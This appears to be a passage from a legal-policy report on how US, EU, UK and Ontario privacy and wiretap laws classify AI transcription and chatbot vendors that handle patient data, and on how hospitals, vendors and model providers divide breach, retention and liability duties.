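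If a BAA forbids the vendor to train on patients' recordings, the vendor is safe under the extension test as long as it complies. Under the capability test, a patient can argue that the vendor could still use recordings held on its own servers. The vendor can answer that a use it has no right to make doesn't sensibly count as a capability, because otherwise every company that hosts voicemail would be an eavesdropper. That is a good answer, but deleting recordings promptly would support it better than a contract term that the parties can change.

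Federal judges in California have mostly let these claims go forward. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service lines sued Google for supplying AI that listened to the calls. Goodwin (2025) reports that in February 2025 the court applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case, rejecting Google's argument that it had only provided a tool. Judge Susan Illston applied the same test that August and allowed claims over an AI assistant that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Holland & Knight (2026) add a November 2025 ruling against Invoca, which sells call-centre software, but say that no clear rule has emerged. In August 2026 another judge let people recorded in online meetings by the Otter.ai notetaker, the plaintiffs most like patients, pursue claims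 of interception and eavesdropping by a third party. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that several plaintiffs lost other claims because they had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. Patients in an exam room should find it easier to allege one.

These rulings all came at the start of a case, when the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Proving them can be much harder. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the shoe company Converse in a suit over its website chat. According to Fisher Phillips, the court found no proof that the chat vendor had read the messages or tried to, even if it could have. An AI vendor would have more trouble with this defence, because its model has to process the words to write the note. The vendor would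 have to argue that processing by software alone doesn't count as "reading" under the statute.

Plaintiffs are also using vendors' own documents against them. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, which allows it to use conversations to improve its services, as evidence that it was listening for its own purposes. A medical vendor could face the same argument if its public policy reserves rights that its BAAs give up. The caller had heard that the call "will be recorded" but says she was not told that an AI company would receive it. A clinic that asks "May I record this visit?" without mentioning the vendor may have the same problem.

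In another of these suits, against the meeting notetaker Granola, the plaintiff tries to get around the federal rule that one participant's consent to recording is enough. That rule doesn't apply when someone records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and the plaintiff argues that Granola's alleged breaches of California law meet that condition. If courts accept this, a vendor that breaks a strict state's law could also be breaking federal law. But the recording must have had a wrongful purpose, and a vendor can reply that its purpose was to produce notes.

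Patients must also show that they were harmed. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google's Gemini read users' emails, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information it had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. A patient with a note drafted from a recorded visit can more easily identify such information than one who knows only that the hospital uses such a tool. Van Alstin cites a local television report that only about a quarter of Dayton Children's providers were using ambient AI in spring 2025, so a patient there could not assume that it had been used in their visit.

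### The Heartland Dental ruling

The fullest ruling in a health care case is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Heartland runs the business side of dental clinics and gave them a RingCentral phone system that transcribes and summarises calls and analyses the caller's tone. Megan Lisota, who had phoned her clinic to make appointments, sued both companies under the federal Wiretap Act.

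Judge Lindsay Jenkins ruled in January 2026 that Lisota had standing to sue, because an unannounced listener on a patient's call resembles the traditional wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs. But the judge dismissed the claim under an exception for communication companies that intercept messages in the ordinary course of business. Lisota argued that connecting a phone call doesn't require AI. The judge answered that RingCentral sells an AI phone system, which it can't provide without listening, and that training its software on calls was at least "incidental" to the service. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers the Phone* follows the case to Lisota's amended complaint in February. Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that the judge permanently dismissed the case on July 24.

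One difficulty is that this reasoning seems to let a company widen its own exemption by advertising more features. Lisota said the defendants' reading left no limit, but the judge concluded that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists", according to Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. The January ruling suggests where that limit lies, since it distinguished earlier cases in which Facebook and Google had allegedly scanned messages to sell advertising.

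An exam-room note-writing tool fits this exception less well because a doctor and patient in the same room don't need a communication company to talk to each other. The ruling also doesn't give a vendor permission under HIPAA, so training that a judge considers incidental to a phone service can still breach a BAA.

A company that transcribes patients' calls would fail HHS's conduit test. The judge did make RingCentral sound like a conduit by calling it "little more than a ministerial intermediary", like a company that prints and mails letters, but only to explain why it had not made Lisota's information public.

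Lisota meant to call her dentist, who had hired Heartland, which had hired RingCentral. The judge did not decide whether Heartland could consent to the listening on the dentist's behalf if the dentist's own staff answered, because neither side had argued the point. That question matters to any clinic whose parent company buys its software.

Winning on the extension test might not protect a California clinic from liability. Section 632 applies to participants as well as outsiders, so a clinic that records a confidential visit without the patient's consent can be liable even if it uses its own tape recorder. The vendor's status then mainly determines whether the vendor is liable too.

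A Washington state judge has treated exam-room audio more like the clinic's own property. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge compared it to handwritten notes and held that patients have no right to a copy. The ruling supports the view that the software is the clinician's notebook, but the case was about access to records, not wiretapping. The ruling also means patients may have to sue over a recording they can't hear.

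### A company working for the patient

Under HHS's 2013 test for personal health record vendors, a company that works directly for the patient is not a business associate. A patient can therefore paste a discharge summary into a chatbot at home without bringing the AI company under HIPAA.

The main federal rule for companies that handle health records for patients is the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, issued in 2009 and revised in 2024. It covers vendors of personal health records and some companies that work with them, but not covered entities or business associates acting as such. To count as a personal health record, a record must be able to draw information from several sources and be managed mainly for the individual. After a breach, the vendor must notify the FTC and, within 60 days, the people affected.

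The FTC brought its first case under the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. The company had shared details of users' medicines and conditions with advertising companies, including Facebook and Google, and paid $1.5 million. Although nobody had hacked GoodRx, the FTC treated the sharing as a breach because users had not authorised it. The 2024 revision added that interpretation to the rule. An AI company that used a patient's uploaded records in ways it had promised not to might therefore have to notify every affected user.

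A chatbot that connects to hospital portals and fitness trackers on the user's behalf fits the definition of a personal health record much better than one that only receives pasted text, which may not qualify. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records.

The rule is a poor fit for a resident's unapproved account, because a chat in which the resident rewrites discharge summaries for twenty patients is not a record that any of those patients manages. If the company is also not a business associate, neither federal breach rule requires it to tell anyone about a leak. The hospital would still have to notify patients if it found out, and state breach laws might apply to the company.

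HHS has revised the Privacy Rule in ways that will send more records to patients' own apps. The final rule came almost six years after the proposal, according to Alder (2026) in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. HHS published it on November 19, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). It takes effect on January 19, 2027, and covered entities have until mid-July to comply. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that patients will get their records faster.

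HHS's original December 2020 proposal defined a "personal health application" much as the FTC defines a personal health record. The app had to manage information mainly for the patient, not for a hospital or the app's developer. Under that definition, an AI company that gathers a patient's records to answer the patient's questions is working for the patient. A company that collects them mostly to improve its model would have a weaker claim to be doing so.

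Hospitals have an incentive to keep the AI assistants they offer separate from those that patients choose themselves. HHS has said since 2019 that a hospital isn't responsible under HIPAA for what an app does with a record the patient asked the hospital to send there, unless the developer supplies the app on the hospital's behalf. A hospital therefore needs a BAA for a vendor's AI assistant in its patient portal, but not for one the patient has chosen.

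### Anyone who holds the record

Under Texas's medical privacy statute, chapter 181 of the Health and Safety Code, a company's status does not depend on whom it works for. The statute uses HIPAA's term "covered entity" but defines it much more broadly, to include anyone who "comes into possession of protected health information". The definition also names business associates, computer management companies and people who run websites.

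When a resident in Houston pastes a discharge summary into a personal AI account, the AI company comes into possession of it, regardless of the hospital's ban or the company's own terms. The possession branch of the definition doesn't mention knowledge, unlike the branch for companies that make a practice of collecting or analysing such information, which requires that the company knew or should have known what it was handling.

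The duties are narrower than HIPAA's. Holders may not sell the information except for a few health care and insurance purposes, may not try to identify people from de-identified data, and must train the employees who handle it. They generally need the patient's authorisation to disclose it electronically, with exceptions for care and payment. Holding the summary is not itself a violation. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one and $250,000 for an intentional one committed for financial gain. The state's attorney general enforces the statute, and patients cannot sue under it.

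A newer Texas law uses the same broad definition of covered entities and, since January 2026, has required them to keep electronic health records under their control physically in the United States. HIPAA has no such requirement. A company might argue that a chat log is not a health record, which is plausible for a single pasted summary but less so for a clinic's draft notes that a vendor stores.

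In September 2024 Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patient records at several Texas hospitals, settled the Texas attorney general's allegations that it had understated how often its summaries contained serious errors. It paid no penalty but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. The case rested on consumer protection law, so it didn't test how far the possession branch reaches. A company outside Texas could argue that the legislature can't have meant to regulate everyone, anywhere, who accidentally receives a Texan's chart.

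California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act covers providers, health plans and their contractors. It also treats some businesses that don't treat patients as providers, including those that offer consumers software designed to hold medical information. A general chatbot doesn't easily fit that description, but a health feature that stores a patient's records might. Whatever its role, a company that receives medical information from a provider generally may not pass it on unless the patient or the statute allows it.

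Health care providers may give medical information to companies that process data or do administrative work for them, without asking the patient. Sutter and MemorialCare could argue that Abridge is such a company. Their argument would weaken if the patients proved that Abridge used the recordings for its own products. Sutter and MemorialCare would then need an authorisation that meets the Act's requirements, including one on type size, so a patient's spoken "yes" at the start of a visit would not be enough.

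The Act lets each patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving any loss. Sutter has already faced such claims, after a thief took an office computer in 2011 with the records of about four million patients. The possible damages were $4 billion, but a California appeals court threw out the case in 2014 because the patients had not alleged that any unauthorised person had looked at the records. After a theft, an AI company that lets no employee see its logs could rely on the same decision, though it would be less help to a company whose reviewers read chats.

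### Processor or controller in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly everyone who handles personal data for non-personal reasons, so it has no separate category for companies outside health care. A company that handles personal data is normally either a controller or a processor working on a controller's behalf. The United Kingdom kept this distinction after leaving the European Union.

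The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to tell controllers from processors in guidelines finalised in 2021. The facts count for more than the labels in a contract. A controller decides the purpose and the "essential means", such as whose data to use, which data, for how long, and who may see it. A processor can choose the "non-essential means", such as the software and the detailed security measures, without becoming a controller.

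Under the GDPR, a note-writing vendor that chooses the model and the servers is still a processor if the hospital decides which visits to record and how long to keep the audio. If the vendor uses the recordings to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and must meet the stricter conditions for health data. Under HIPAA, the same conduct makes the vendor a business associate that has broken the rules. The GDPR adds duties that the vendor owes directly to patients, including informing them and answering their requests.

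A consumer account is more likely to make the company a controller, because the company sets its own retention periods and decides whether to train on chats. The Board accepts that a processor may offer its own non-negotiable standard terms, so a hospital's lack of bargaining power does not by itself make the company a controller.

European law also uses the phrase "mere conduit", but to protect network companies from liability for unlawful material that their users send. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace could not use the related protection for hosts to avoid its GDPR duties. A user had posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The court held that the marketplace was a controller and should have checked for sensitive data before publishing. An AI company doesn't publish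 a private chat, but the ruling still weakens the defence that users supplied the data.

Controllers also learn more about the chain of processors. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor, and the Board said in 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every company down the chain readily available. HHS refused to require even a list of such companies on request. Also in 2024, the Board said it considers a trained model anonymous only if the chance of extracting or obtaining someone's personal data from it is insignificant, so the weights themselves can remain subject to the GDPR.

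In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London began giving identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, which acted as its processor in testing an app that warns of kidney injury. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the hospital had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected this use. The finding was against the hospital because it was the controller, and the regulator made none against DeepMind as the processor. A business associate agreement would not protect an American vendor as much today.

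NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, its term for these note-writing tools, also puts much of the work on the organisation that deploys them. It tells NHS bodies to assess the data protection and clinical risks before deployment, and warns that they may still be liable for claims arising from a tool's use. It also says that a tool that summarises visits with generative AI is likely to be a medical device, a category that none of the privacy laws include. The maker of such a device has duties to ensure the product is safe, as well as duties over how it handles data.

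### Agent or service provider in Ontario

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act of 2004 distinguishes more finely between kinds of vendor. Hospitals and clinicians are "custodians". An "agent" handles patient information with the custodian's authorisation and for the custodian's purposes, not its own. An "electronic service provider", which is not an agent, supplies the technical means for a custodian to handle information. It may use the information only as needed to provide the service and may not disclose it.

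A note-writing vendor fits the description of an agent because it does some of the clinic's work with the information. A company that rents out servers looks more like an electronic service provider. Its status falls between HIPAA's conduit and business associate categories, and it has a short list of duties even though it has been given no clinical task.

Both categories fit unapproved tools badly. In September 2024, an Otter notetaker joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where doctors were discussing liver patients. It belonged to a physician who had left the hospital the year before but still had the invitation in a personal calendar. Afterwards it emailed 65 people a link to a transcript, including some who no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital had not authorised the notetaker, so its maker could hardly be an agent, and the maker was not supplying the hospital's systems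 either. The provincial privacy regulator treated the incident as a breach by the hospital. HIPAA's definition of a business associate does not expressly require authorisation, so the status of a resident's chatbot is harder to decide in the United States.

### An information fiduciary

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies that invite people to trust them with personal information should owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These would be similar to a doctor's or lawyer's fiduciary duties but lighter. Whether a company falls into this category would not depend on contracts or on who holds the data.

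Balkin was partly responding to a constitutional problem. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Companies can use that decision to challenge other privacy laws. Balkin answered that the law has long stopped doctors from exploiting what patients tell them, and that nobody considers this censorship.

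Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that doctors' duties to patients generally come first, while the directors of a company such as Facebook owe their loyalty to its stockholders. They argued that a company that earns its money by studying users and selling their attention can't be loyal to them without abandoning its business. They also feared that vague duties would replace stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' business model or size. Balkin responded in 2020 that directors must obey the law even when it costs stockholders money, and that fiduciary duties would be part of that law.

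The stockholder objection applies to AI companies too, but the advertising objection is weaker where a hospital pays for the service. A vendor that earns its income from subscriptions has less reason to exploit patients, though it still has reason to train on their data. The provider of a free chatbot funded by advertising would be closer to the companies Khan and Pozen had in mind.

Balkin's information fiduciary theory suits a patient who confides in a chatbot better than one whose doctor uses it. When a resident pastes in a discharge summary, the patient has trusted the hospital and may never have heard of the AI company. American courts already recognise a fiduciary relationship between patient and hospital to some extent. In the Geisinger litigation, patients accused the health system, but not its software vendor, of breaching a fiduciary duty. Congress has considered bills that would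 impose such duties on online companies, including the Data Care Act, but has not passed one. An AI company therefore has no general duty of this kind today, though a legislature could create one.

### What triggers each category

| Category | What triggers it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper, US federal law | Intercepting a conversation without any participant's consent, or for a criminal or wrongful purpose | Get one participant's consent, unless an exception applies |
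| Eavesdropper, California | Recording a confidential conversation, or intercepting a call as an outsider | Get every participant's consent |
| Supplier to the patient, FTC rule | Running a personal health record outside HIPAA | Notify users and the FTC of breaches, including unauthorised sharing |
| Holder, Texas | Coming into possession of PHI | Train staff; don't sell the data or re-identify patients |
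| Recipient or deemed provider, California | Receiving medical information from a provider, or offering consumers software designed to hold it | Keep it confidential; pass it on only with permission from the patient or the statute |
| Processor, EU and UK | Handling data for the hospital's purposes | Follow the hospital's instructions; secure the data; get approval for subcontractors |
| Controller, EU and UK | Deciding why and by what essential means to use the data | Have a legal basis; inform patients and answer their requests |
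| Agent, Ontario | Handling information for a custodian with its authorisation | Stay within that authorisation; tell the custodian about any loss or misuse |
| Electronic service provider, Ontario | Supplying a custodian's technical systems without being its agent | Use the information only to provide the service; don't disclose it |
| Information fiduciary, proposed | Inviting people to entrust personal information to the company | Care, confidentiality and loyalty |

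## Which party should carry which duty?

A hospital, a note-writing vendor and a model provider can all face claims over the same leaked discharge summary, but that doesn't settle which of them should have closed an old login or deleted a transcript. HIPAA leaves much of this division of duties to their contracts, within limits that HHS has described.

### Putting the division in writing

In its cloud guidance, HHS tells cloud companies that can't read the data they hold to confirm in writing with their customers, in the BAA or another document, how each party will meet the Security Rule's requirements. A hospital and an AI company have more duties to divide, because the AI company can read the text.

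If the contract leaves a security feature to the customer and the customer neglects it, OCR will treat that as important when it investigates either party. A cloud company is not responsible for failures "attributable solely to the actions or inactions of the customer". For example, if the contract makes the hospital responsible for closing accounts and the hospital leaves a former resident's AI workspace account open, the provider should not be responsible when the resident logs in a month later. But if the hospital closed the account and the provider's phone app kept the resident signed in, the failure is no longer solely the hospital's.

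Besides the BAA, the parties often sign a service level agreement, which covers matters such as reliability, backups and the return of data. HHS warns that neither document may prevent a customer from accessing its own patient data. This could be a problem for AI companies that suspend accounts flagged for misuse. If a hospital's account were suspended because a classifier mistook a toxicologist's questions for plans to poison someone, the hospital would still need a way to retrieve its chats.

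The parties can also decide how to report security incidents. HIPAA's definition includes failed attempts at unauthorised access, so reporting each incident separately would overwhelm a hospital with notices about wrong passwords. HHS lets the BAA set the detail, frequency and format of reports according to the threat. A hospital might accept a monthly count of failed attempts but require a phone call the same day for a successful one.

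HIPAA gives customers no right to audit a cloud company or see its security documents, though they can ask for both in the contract. A large health system may get these terms, but a three-doctor practice that accepts a standard BAA on screen probably won't. Dividing duties by contract therefore tends to favour whoever drafted the contract.

### When a hospital answers for its vendor

Under section 160.402(c) of the HIPAA regulations, a hospital that has met all its contract obligations can still be liable for a vendor's violation if the vendor is its agent and acts within the scope of that agency. An application vendor is liable in the same way for a model provider that is its agent. Until the Omnibus Rule removed the exception in 2013, a covered entity with a proper BAA could generally avoid this liability if it didn't know of a pattern of violations.

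Federal common law determines who is an agent. A contract that calls the vendor an "independent contractor" doesn't settle the matter, and the hospital's right to direct the work as it proceeds counts toward agency even if the hospital never uses it. In 2013, for example, HHS said that a BAA requiring the vendor to provide patients' records "based on the instructions to be provided by" the covered entity would make the vendor an agent for that task.

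The rule therefore discourages American hospitals from supervising their vendors closely, whereas the GDPR requires a processor to act on the controller's documented instructions. An American hospital can reduce the problem by writing requirements such as a deletion period or a ban on model training into the original contract, and by reserving no general right to direct the vendor's staff. Changing a setting in the vendor's product probably doesn't count as instructing the vendor, just as adjusting a rented machine doesn't make its owner an agent, but HHS hasn't addressed that point for AI tools.

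### Who can do each job most cheaply

A written division of duties works best if each duty goes to a party that can perform it easily. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability to fall on whoever is "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and to prevent or reduce the harm, according to Nashville Medical News. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the "cheapest cost avoider". The AMA had injuries to patients in mind, but the test suits patient data too.

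In the table, "Lead" marks the party that can do the job at the lowest cost. Where both companies lead, each does so for its own systems. A solo physician does the work in both the clinician's and the organisation's columns.

| Duty | Clinician | Organisation | Application vendor | Model provider | Who already has the duty under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Uses approved tools only | Lead: assesses risks and approves tools | Discloses which models it uses | States which features its BAA covers | Organisation, through its risk analysis |
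| Contract | Signs only with authority | Lead: signs a BAA with its direct supplier | Signs one with the model provider | Signs one with its cloud host | Whoever passes PHI to a business associate |
| Access control | Keeps logins private | Lead: opens and closes staff accounts | Limits its own staff's access | Limits its own staff's access | Organisation and both companies |
| Limiting data entered | Lead for pasted text | Sets rules and trains staff | Lead for data its software collects | Warns users who have no BAA | Organisation and both companies |
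| Logs of who saw what | None | Reviews them | Lead | Lead | Organisation and both companies |
| Retention | None | Lead: chooses the periods | Applies them and passes them on | Offers short periods and applies them | Nobody, while the contract lasts |
| Human review of prompts | Keeps charts out of support requests | Sets limits in the BAA | Lead: restricts which staff can read them | Lead: restricts which staff can read them | Both companies |
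| Subcontractors | None | Asks for a list | Lead: signs BAAs and reports changes | Lead: signs BAAs and reports changes | Each company that hires one |
| Breach notice | Reports mistakes at once | Lead: tells patients and HHS | Tells the organisation | Tells its direct customer | Organisation and both companies, as shown |
| Checking output | Lead: reads the draft before using it | Allows time for checking; samples drafts | Measures errors | Announces model changes | Nobody; negligence law looks mostly to the clinician |
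| Deletion | Clears copies from personal devices | Asks for confirmation | Lead | Lead | Both companies, when the contract ends, if feasible |

The organisation should choose the tool because it can study a vendor once for thousands of clinicians, and a resident on a night shift can't be expected to compare subcontractor lists. The AMA takes the same view in a toolkit for health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* lists vendor evaluation and oversight among the toolkit's topics, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* adds rules on permitted and prohibited uses and staff training.

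Who should limit the data depends on how it reaches the model. A resident who pastes in a discharge summary can remove the phone number of the patient's daughter in seconds, whereas the model provider would have to guess whether the number mattered. But when the vendor's software opens the chart, the clinician may never see what it sends, and the vendor decides whether the model gets one note or ten years of notes.

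HHS's refusal to make vendors name their subcontractors puts the burden on the wrong party, because a vendor could easily email an updated list, while a clinic would have to investigate to find out who they are. The clinic is best placed to set retention periods because it knows when clinicians have signed their notes and no longer need the recordings.

Clinicians can catch some errors more easily than anyone else, but not others. Only someone who was in the room knows whether the doctor listened to the patient's heart. But a clinician who sees ten drafts a day can't tell that a new version of the model omits allergies in one draft out of 200. The vendor should test for that kind of error, since testing can reveal it.

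### One discharge summary, four arrangements

Suppose a resident wants a plain-English version of the discharge summary for a patient going home after heart surgery. If the resident uses a consumer account, no BAA binds the model provider and the hospital can't see the chat, so the only dependable protection is for the resident to remove the identifiers before pasting. The hospital can help most by already offering an approved tool that is just as easy to use, because a ban alone doesn't remove the need to rewrite the summary.

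If the resident pastes the summary with the patient's name in it and the hospital finds out, the hospital must decide whether to notify the patient. The Breach Notification Rule requires it to consider at least four factors:

- how sensitive and identifiable the information is
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

A name next to a cardiac diagnosis makes it more likely that the hospital must give notice of a breach, and so does a recipient that never agreed to protect the data. Written confirmation that the company has deleted the chat and did not train on it makes notice less likely to be required. Without it, the hospital would struggle to show a low probability that the information was compromised.

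In the hospital's contracted workspace, the hospital, the provider and the resident share the work. The hospital has signed the BAA, linked logins to its staff directory, set a date for old chats to expire and switched off features the BAA doesn't cover. The provider secures its servers and limits which of its employees can read chats. The resident still leaves out the daughter's phone number and checks the new version against the original, especially the drug doses. If an administrator had switched on a connector outside the BAA and the summary had leaked through it, the hospital would be responsible, as long as the provider had described the connector accurately.

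With an embedded model, the vendor's software might open the chart, write the plain-English version and present it for approval. The resident has entered nothing, so the vendor has to limit what the model receives. The vendor also chooses the model provider and must pass on to it any limits in the hospital's BAA. The hospital relies mainly on its contract with the vendor and its power to end that contract. The resident still has to check the draft, which may be harder to do carefully when the text already looks finished.

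A hospital that runs a model locally becomes its own model provider. It needs no BAA for the model and doesn't have to trust another company's promise to delete data. But it must update the servers, protect the logs and detect break-ins itself. A large health system may do this well, but a small practice would probably do it worse than an outside provider.

### Following a breach

Suppose the hospital used the embedded tool, and hackers copied the model provider's logs, including summaries of 20,000 of the hospital's patients. The model provider discovers the theft on March 1 and tells the application vendor on March 30. The vendor tells the hospital on April 28. Each company met its 60-day deadline, but each would have to explain why it needed four weeks.

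The hospital's own 60-day notification period normally starts when it learns of the breach. If the vendor is its agent, however, the vendor's knowledge counts as the hospital's, so the period starts when the vendor learns of the breach.

| Relationship between the parties | Hospital's 60 days start | Last day to notify patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company is an agent | April 28 | June 27 |
| The vendor is the hospital's agent | March 30 | May 29 |
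| The vendor is the hospital's agent, and the model provider is the vendor's | March 1 | April 30 |

In the last case, the hospital would have two days to write to 20,000 people. HHS lets a BAA require faster reporting than the rule does, and such a requirement would remove most of this risk.

The letters must describe what happened, what kinds of information were involved, what patients can do to protect themselves, what the hospital is doing and how to contact it. Because the breach affects more than 500 people, the hospital must notify HHS when it sends the letters, and it must also tell the news media if more than 500 of those people live in one state. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, such as the single summary in a consumer account, the hospital can report to HHS after the end of the year.

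The hospital can pay the vendor to send the letters, but it is usually better off sending them itself, because it has current addresses and patients might mistake a letter from an unfamiliar software company for a scam.

Patients receive no share of any penalties that OCR collects over the breach. The HITECH Act told HHS to write rules within three years for sharing penalties with people harmed, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS does not plan to propose them until November 2027. The firm expects it will be hard to decide who has been harmed and how much they should get. For now, patients who want compensation generally have to sue.

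### Who ends up paying

Contracts can shift the cost between the parties. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. HIPAA requires neither. Software companies often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, sometimes with a higher cap for data breaches. These terms bind only the parties, so OCR and patients can ignore them.

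Suppose the hospital pays the application vendor $90,000 a year. Letters, a helpline and credit monitoring cost $12 for each of the 20,000 patients, or $240,000, and lawyers and investigators cost another $60,000. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the hospital recovers at most $90,000 of its $300,000, compared with $270,000 if the cap is three years' fees.

A higher cap helps only if the vendor can pay. A theft from a model provider may affect every customer of the vendor on the same day. If 100 similar hospitals each claimed $90,000, the vendor would owe $9 million. If its own contract with the model provider capped recovery at that year's fees of, say, $1 million, it would be $8 million short. The hospitals could then be in Virtua's position, with a vendor that has dissolved or can't pay. Before signing, a hospital should ask about the vendor's insurance as well as the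 cap, including whether the policy covers an incident at a subcontractor.

In an indemnity clause, a vendor may promise to cover the hospital's losses, or ask the hospital or its physicians to cover the vendor's. A clause that makes a clinic pay for claims "arising from use of the service" deserves close review, because those claims could stem from a breach the vendor caused.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Terms that make customers responsible for whatever they enter would protect an AI vendor much less against OCR, because a business associate has duties under HIPAA that its customers can't waive.

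### What the proposed Security Rule would ask of vendors

HHS has proposed to move some of these duties out of contracts and into law. The Security Rule now treats certain safeguards, including encryption, as "addressable", which lets an organisation use an alternative if it documents why the safeguard isn't reasonable for it. Under the proposal HHS published in January 2025, nearly all of these would become mandatory for covered entities and business associates alike. Vendors would have to:

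- encrypt patient data in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions
- use multi-factor authentication
- keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how patient data moves through it, and update both at least once a year
- scan for weaknesses every six months and test their defences against a simulated attack every year
- tell the customer within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan, the procedure for emergencies such as a ransomware attack

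A covered entity would also have to get written verification from each business associate, at least once a year, that it has the required technical safeguards. An expert would have to analyse the vendor's systems, and someone with authority at the vendor would have to certify the result. Vendors would need the same verification from their subcontractors. The clinic would get evidence of its vendor's security without having to negotiate for it, but would still get none about the model provider unless the vendor chose to share it.

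Several of these rules cover failures in the transcription cases, such as Perry Johnson's lack of encryption and multi-factor authentication. The proposal would also require a company to tell certain other organisations within 24 hours of ending an employee's access to their patient data. Prompt notice could have let Geisinger close the login of Nuance's dismissed engineer before he copied its records.

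The proposal fits AI less well in other respects. In its preamble, HHS said organisations should include AI tools that handle patient data in their inventories and risk analyses. But the rule would apply to companies that are already business associates, so it would not cover a consumer account whose provider is not one. It also barely addresses how long a company may keep prompts, because it concerns how well a company protects the data it holds.

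Cost is the main objection. HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and a small clinic would have to collect certificates every year from every supplier, from its billing company to its note-writing tool. Alston & Bird describes strong industry pushback and hopes that OCR would quietly drop the rule, but thinks some form of it will likely survive. HHS has moved the target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that HHS has also reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and suspects that HHS will keep only the less controversial proposals that reduce risk most.

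Clinics can use parts of the rule without waiting for it. A clinic with some bargaining power can put the 24-hour notices and the yearly verification into its next BAA. Multi-factor authentication costs little enough that clinics can require it from any vendor.

### The AMA's proposal to shift liability

The most detailed recent proposal for dividing responsibility is a framework the AMA published on October 29, 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) says the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of the technology's development and use, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

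Bettelheim reports that two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a tool that causes a harmful error, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible.

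The proposal concerns injuries, but parts of it would also apply to leaks. Compulsory insurance would help when a vendor can't pay after a breach, a problem neither HIPAA nor the proposed Security Rule addresses. Making whoever requires a tool responsible for it would change little for privacy, since the hospital already has the main HIPAA duties for tools its staff must use. The shield wouldn't help a resident who pasted a chart into a consumer account, because a company that bars patient data from the account didn't intend that use.

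A liability shield has a drawback even for injuries. Physicians can catch an invented heart examination more easily than anyone else, but they may check less carefully if they can't be liable for missing it. The AMA's best examples involve errors that a physician could not have caught. Bettelheim describes a system that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may have no way to verify the information behind it. The AMA's principle about who is best positioned to avert harm would support protecting physicians from liability for hidden errors, but not for those a careful reading would reveal. Legislators would have to write that distinction into the shield, and courts would then have to decide which errors were visible.

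The AMA represents physicians, so it prefers to place liability elsewhere, and other groups also tend to favour rules that suit their members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because outsiders struggle to spot flaws in them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that different parties are responsible in different cases, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

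### Privacy groups and consent to training

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wants HHS to put protecting patients ahead of speeding up the use of AI. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) responded to the department's request for views on AI in clinical care. EPIC asks for rules that limit health care AI systems to the minimum necessary patient data, a review of whether current de-identification methods still work, and stronger security. It would allow training on a patient's de-identified data only with separate and explicit consent, which a hospital couldn't include in its ordinary admission forms.

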